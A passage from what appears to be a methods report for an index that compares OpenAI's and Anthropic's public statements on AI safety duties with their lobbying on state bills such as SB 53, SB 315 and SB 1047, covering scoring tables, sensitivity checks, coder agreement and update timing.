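Lehane also listed support for independent audits in a Massachusetts bill and endorsed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that the legislature had already passed. The California bills would set standards for assessors and auditors without requiring developers to hire them, so they score +1.

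| Lobbying | Weight | Licensing | Testing | Audit | Incidents | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: supported SB 3444 | 3 | – | – | – | – | -2 |
| OpenAI: supported SB 315 | 3 | – | +1 | +2 | +2 | – |
| OpenAI: asked for a stricter SB 53 | 4 | – | – | – | +2 | – |
| OpenAI: supported Massachusetts audits | 3 | – | – | +2 | – | – |
| OpenAI: endorsed SB 813 late | 1 | – | – | +1 | – | – |
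| OpenAI: endorsed AB 1405 late | 1 | – | – | +1 | – | – |
| Anthropic: opposed SB 3444 | 3 | – | – | – | – | +2 |
| Anthropic: supported SB 3261 | 3 | – | – | – | +2 | – |
| Anthropic: supported SB 315 | 3 | – | +1 | +2 | +2 | – |
| Anthropic: reportedly pitched a federal bill on blocking releases | 1 | +1 | – | – | – | – |

Testing, audit and liability are the three duties for which every company has enough evidence of both its public statements and its lobbying. The only average that needs much arithmetic is OpenAI's score for lobbying on audits, which is (3×2 + 3×2 + 1×1 + 1×1) ÷ 8 = 1.75.

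| Duty | OpenAI, statements | OpenAI, lobbying | Anthropic, statements | Anthropic, lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Audit | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Liability | 1.00 | -2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average | S = 1.33 | L = 0.25 | S = 2.00 | L = 1.67 |

OpenAI's gap is therefore 1.08 and Anthropic's is 0.33.

Almost all of OpenAI's gap comes from liability. But OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April and published its blueprint in June, so it may have changed its position in between. Even within a one-year window, a change of position can look like a gap between statements and lobbying. When all of a company's lobbying on a duty comes before all of its statements, or the reverse, the index should mark the gap as a possible change.

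Anthropic's gap comes entirely from testing, and it has an innocent explanation. None of the state bills in the table required the tests Anthropic had proposed, so supporting those bills could not earn the company more than +1. OpenAI has a similar problem on audits, where endorsing two modest bills lowered its average from 2.00 to 1.75, even though a company should not lose points for supporting an additional safeguard.

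The team can address this by reporting the highest L that each company could have reached on the same bills. For Anthropic that is 1.67, which is also its actual score. For OpenAI it is 1.58, compared with an actual score of 0.25.

The index should list trade associations' positions beside the company scores without averaging them in. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An index that assumed developers agree with their industry's associations would have wrongly counted both companies as opponents of the bill.

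Companies also differ in how active they are. OpenAI took a position on six bills in the table and Anthropic on four, but Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

### Does the ranking survive?

Changing the assumptions one at a time gives these results.

| Assumption | OpenAI's L | Anthropic's L | OpenAI's gap | Anthropic's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
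| All weights equal | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic asked for the SB 315 amendments | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| Liability left out | 1.38 | 1.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The weights make little difference to the index, but how it treats amendments matters a great deal. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that changes to SB 315 followed recommendations and requests from a state agency, a group called Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The changes moved a deadline, apparently the one for audits, from 2027 to 2028, made clear that the bill created no civil liability, and added some requirements. It is unclear who asked for which changes, so the original calculation ignores them.

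The third row shows the result if Anthropic asked for both the delay and the liability clause. This adds a score of -1 on audits and another -1 on liability, each with a weight of 4, and makes Anthropic's gap larger than OpenAI's. Leaving out liability also reverses the order of the gaps, although it removes only one OpenAI record.

Anthropic has the higher lobbying score in every row, though only narrowly in the last. The companies tie at 1.50 if OpenAI's two late endorsements are also left out. This evidence supports the conclusion that Anthropic's lobbying favored binding duties at least as much as OpenAI's in 2026, but it is not enough to rank the companies by their gaps.

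### "Support if amended"

The letters on SB 1047 are harder to score because one company wanted to rewrite the bill, while the other objected mostly to a state, rather than the federal government, setting the rules. The table covers lobbying in 2024 and 2025.

| Lobbying | Weight | Testing | Audit | Incidents | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: letter against SB 1047, August 2024 | 4 | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 |
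| OpenAI: letter on state compliance, August 2025 | 4 | -1 | – | -1 | – |
| Anthropic: "support if amended", July 2024 | 4 | -1 | – | +2 | +2 |
| Anthropic: letter to Newsom, August 2024 | 4 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Anthropic: endorsement of SB 53, September 2025 | 3 | +1 | – | +2 | – |

In the July letter, Anthropic's request for 15 days to report incidents scores +2 because it still meets the benchmark's minimum. Its request to stop the state from enforcing the content of safety plans scores -1 on testing because developers would still have had to follow their own plans. Its liability proposal scores +2.

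The letter did not discuss audits, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed requiring them from 2028. The version that passed would have required them from 2026. Coders should therefore record which version of a bill each letter concerns.

In August, Anthropic worried that badly implemented audits might draw attention away from the main safety issues, but it also thought audits might work well, so its position scores 0.

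These scores give Anthropic averages of 0.27 on testing, 0 on audits, 1.64 on incident reporting and 2 on liability, for an L of 0.98. OpenAI's averages are -1.5, -2, -1.5 and -2, for an L of -1.75.

A stricter coder might score any request to weaken a pending bill as -1, even if the weakened duty still met the minimum. Anthropic's request for 15 days would then lower its L to 0.70. This rule is defensible, since the company did ask for less than legislators had proposed. But it makes the score depend on how demanding the first draft was, and sponsors sometimes include provisions they expect to give up.

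OpenAI might deserve a more lenient score, because its letter supported the bill's goal of safe development. According to Silicon Republic, Wiener said OpenAI acknowledged in the letter that the bill could be implemented. A coder could treat an objection to which level of government regulates as milder than an objection to the duty itself, and score the letter -1 throughout. That would raise OpenAI's L to -1.00. The original score is -2 because none of the federal bills named in the letter would have replaced the state's duties.

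The same test applies to preemption. A company that wants to block state laws without replacing them scores -2 on every duty those laws contain. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. That condition protects the existing duties, so it would not lower the company's score.

On the same four duties, OpenAI's L rose from -1.75 in 2024 and 2025 to 0.69 in 2026, and Anthropic's rose from 0.98 to 1.75. Publishing each period separately makes OpenAI's change visible.

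### Silence and missing records

If a company says nothing about a duty, the cell stays empty, because a zero would wrongly indicate a considered neutral position. The AI index should print the number of duties on which it has evidence, rather than redistribute an empty cell's weight as InfluenceMap does. In 2026, the example has lobbying evidence on four of the six duties for OpenAI and on five for Anthropic, though the evidence for one of Anthropic's five comes from a single press report.

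Chinese developers would have mostly empty rows, partly because China already imposes some of these duties. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes China's requirements for security assessments before launch, algorithm registration and official approval for public use. By March 2024, providers had registered 546 models, about 70 of them large language models. A company that complies with such rules has not necessarily supported them. Companies also help shape Chinese rules through consultations, but without public letters the index would have little to score.

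The index should list Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai as "insufficient evidence" and leave them out of the rankings. Someone who reads Chinese should search for their comments on draft rules and standards. Scores based only on their statements in English would measure their public relations abroad more than their lobbying.

An index can score famous companies too low because journalists and campaigners request more of their lobbying documents. If companies tend to support binding rules less in private than in public, the most closely watched company will get the lowest score even when all companies behave alike.

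The team can reduce this bias by starting from a fixed list of bills instead of from news stories. For each bill, it would check the same committee analyses, letters and company websites for all ten companies and record whether it found anything. It should also publish a second set of scores that leaves out released documents and press reports, since these exist only for companies that attracted attention. If a company's score drops sharply when those sources are included, there may be a real gap between its public statements and its lobbying, or investigators may only have been more persistent in looking into it.

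### Companies that learn the rules

Once investors or journalists use an index, companies have a reason to raise their scores without changing what they want. The easiest way is to endorse weak bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that mirror industry practice have become law, while stricter ones have stalled. A company could therefore endorse a series of bills that require only what it already does. The fixed minimums limit this, because a bill below the minimum earns +1 at most. But SB 53 meets the minimum for incident reporting, so a company that already reports incidents can earn +2 for endorsing a requirement it already meets. The team should note beside each score whether the bill would have required the company to change anything.

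A company might also wait until a bill is certain to pass before endorsing it. Endorsements made after the legislature passes a bill have a weight of 1, and praise after the governor signs it doesn't count as lobbying. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, although the company had sought a way around the bill while it was pending. The post acknowledges that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills it now supported. Coders can use a company's account of its past positions to find documents, but not as a substitute for them.

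A company could not improve its score by sending many letters on one bill, because the index has only one score per company for each duty in each version of a bill. If a company opposed a bill quietly through an association, that opposition would appear only in the separate association results, which is a reason to print them on the same page as the company scores.

The gap is the easiest number to game, because a company can shrink it by promising less in public. The team should therefore publish the gap only alongside S and L, and should not publish a ranking of companies by it.

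### Two coders and one bad table

Errors in the data can do more damage than a poor choice of weights. In an appendix table, Chun and colleagues list OpenAI as "Pro" SB 1047, but OpenAI's letter on the bill is headed "OPPOSE". The table also lists Anthropic as "Pro" without mentioning its conditions or doubts. It calls the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, "Anthony" and describes Nancy Pelosi as a senator, though she sat in the House.

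The paper's source for OpenAI's position is a shortened link, so readers cannot tell from the table what it refers to. The paper also cites an article about AI employees who supported the bill, so someone may have confused the company with its employees.

If a coder had copied that entry and scored SB 1047 as +2 on all four duties, OpenAI's L for 2024 and 2025 would have been 1.25 instead of -1.75, putting it above Anthropic. A coder should therefore always open the original document before taking a position from someone else's table, and each entry should include an exact quotation and a saved copy of the document.

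Two people should score every document separately, before discussing it. Where possible, someone else should first remove the company's name, though a coder who follows the subject will often recognise it anyway. The team can then measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat results between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative. The version that suits this index squares the difference between the two scores, so confusing +2 with -2 counts sixteen times as much as confusing +2 with +1.

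Suppose a second coder checked the 14 scores in the 2026 lobbying table and disagreed on three by one point each, changing the two late endorsements to 0 and Anthropic's liability score to +1. The observed disagreement would be 3 ÷ 14, or 0.21. The average squared difference between all possible pairs of scores would be 2.46, so alpha would be 1 − 0.21 ÷ 2.46, or 0.91.

The high alpha depends heavily on one record, OpenAI's -2 on liability. Without it, nearly all the scores are +1 or +2, coders are much more likely to agree by chance, and alpha drops to 0.73. The team should calculate alpha on at least a hundred scores from all the companies and publish it with the percentage of exact matches. It should also report how often the coders disagreed about whether a document took a position at all, since alpha leaves out any cell that only one of them filled.

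After discussion, the coders would enter an agreed score. If they still disagreed, the index should show both scores and use their average.

### When to update

InfluenceMap updates its assessments of the most active companies every week and those of the least active once a year. A team of two could publish four editions a year, each shortly after the quarterly deadline for federal lobbying reports.

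| Date | What becomes available | What the team updates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January, April, July and October | LD-2 reports | Activity levels |
| 31 January | Super PACs' year-end reports | Company donations, listed separately |
| Late May and June | Positions on bills as the Illinois and New York sessions end | Lobbying scores |
| September and early October | Letters as California's governor decides on bills | Lobbying scores |
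| Once a year, on a date that varies by company | EU Transparency Register entries | Activity levels and association memberships |

Letters and committee analyses matter more than the fixed filings, so the team should collect them when a committee hears a bill. The index should file released papers under the date they were written and correct the old edition, with a note explaining the change. Otherwise a paper written in 2022 but released in 2023 would be counted in the wrong year.

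### Testing the scores

A useful index should predict what a company will do next. To test this, the team building the index would freeze its scores before each new bill, predict which companies would support each duty in the bill, and compare the predictions with what the companies did.

The records above allow a rough test of the index with six predictions, five of which are correct. Scores from 2024 predict that Anthropic would support SB 53 and that OpenAI would try to weaken it. Scores from 2024 and 2025 predict Anthropic's support for SB 315 but not OpenAI's. The liability scores predict the companies' opposite positions on SB 3444.

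Getting five out of six right is weak evidence for the index, because the scorer already knew the results and a much simpler rule, that each company will treat a duty as it did last time, gets the same five right. The index would be worth the extra work only if it beat that rule over perhaps thirty new predictions. The one miss is the case readers would most want to know about in advance, since OpenAI was changing its position. A rise in OpenAI's statement scores before its lobbying changed might have served as a warning, and the team could test that too.

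It is harder to test whether companies' domestic positions predict their positions on international rules. In the 2026 example, OpenAI and Anthropic both score +1 for their statements on international verification, so there is no difference between them to predict. The example also has no evidence of either company lobbying on the issue, so their statements can't be compared with their lobbying.

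A company's positions on domestic and international rules may be only weakly connected. It might oppose a costly duty at home but welcome an international one that also binds its rivals. It might also support international rules because they seem unlikely to be adopted, or use them to avoid domestic ones, as Lehane proposed with the EU code in 2025.

For now, the team could compare companies' positions on the same duty in the United States and the EU. Outside evaluation is the best candidate, because released papers show what Google and Microsoft asked for in Europe, and both companies can take positions on American audit bills. If companies' positions on audits differ between the US and the EU, there is little reason to expect them to stay the same for a treaty. Testing positions on verification itself would require a draft text that governments were seriously negotiating, and written responses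 to it from at least eight or ten developers.
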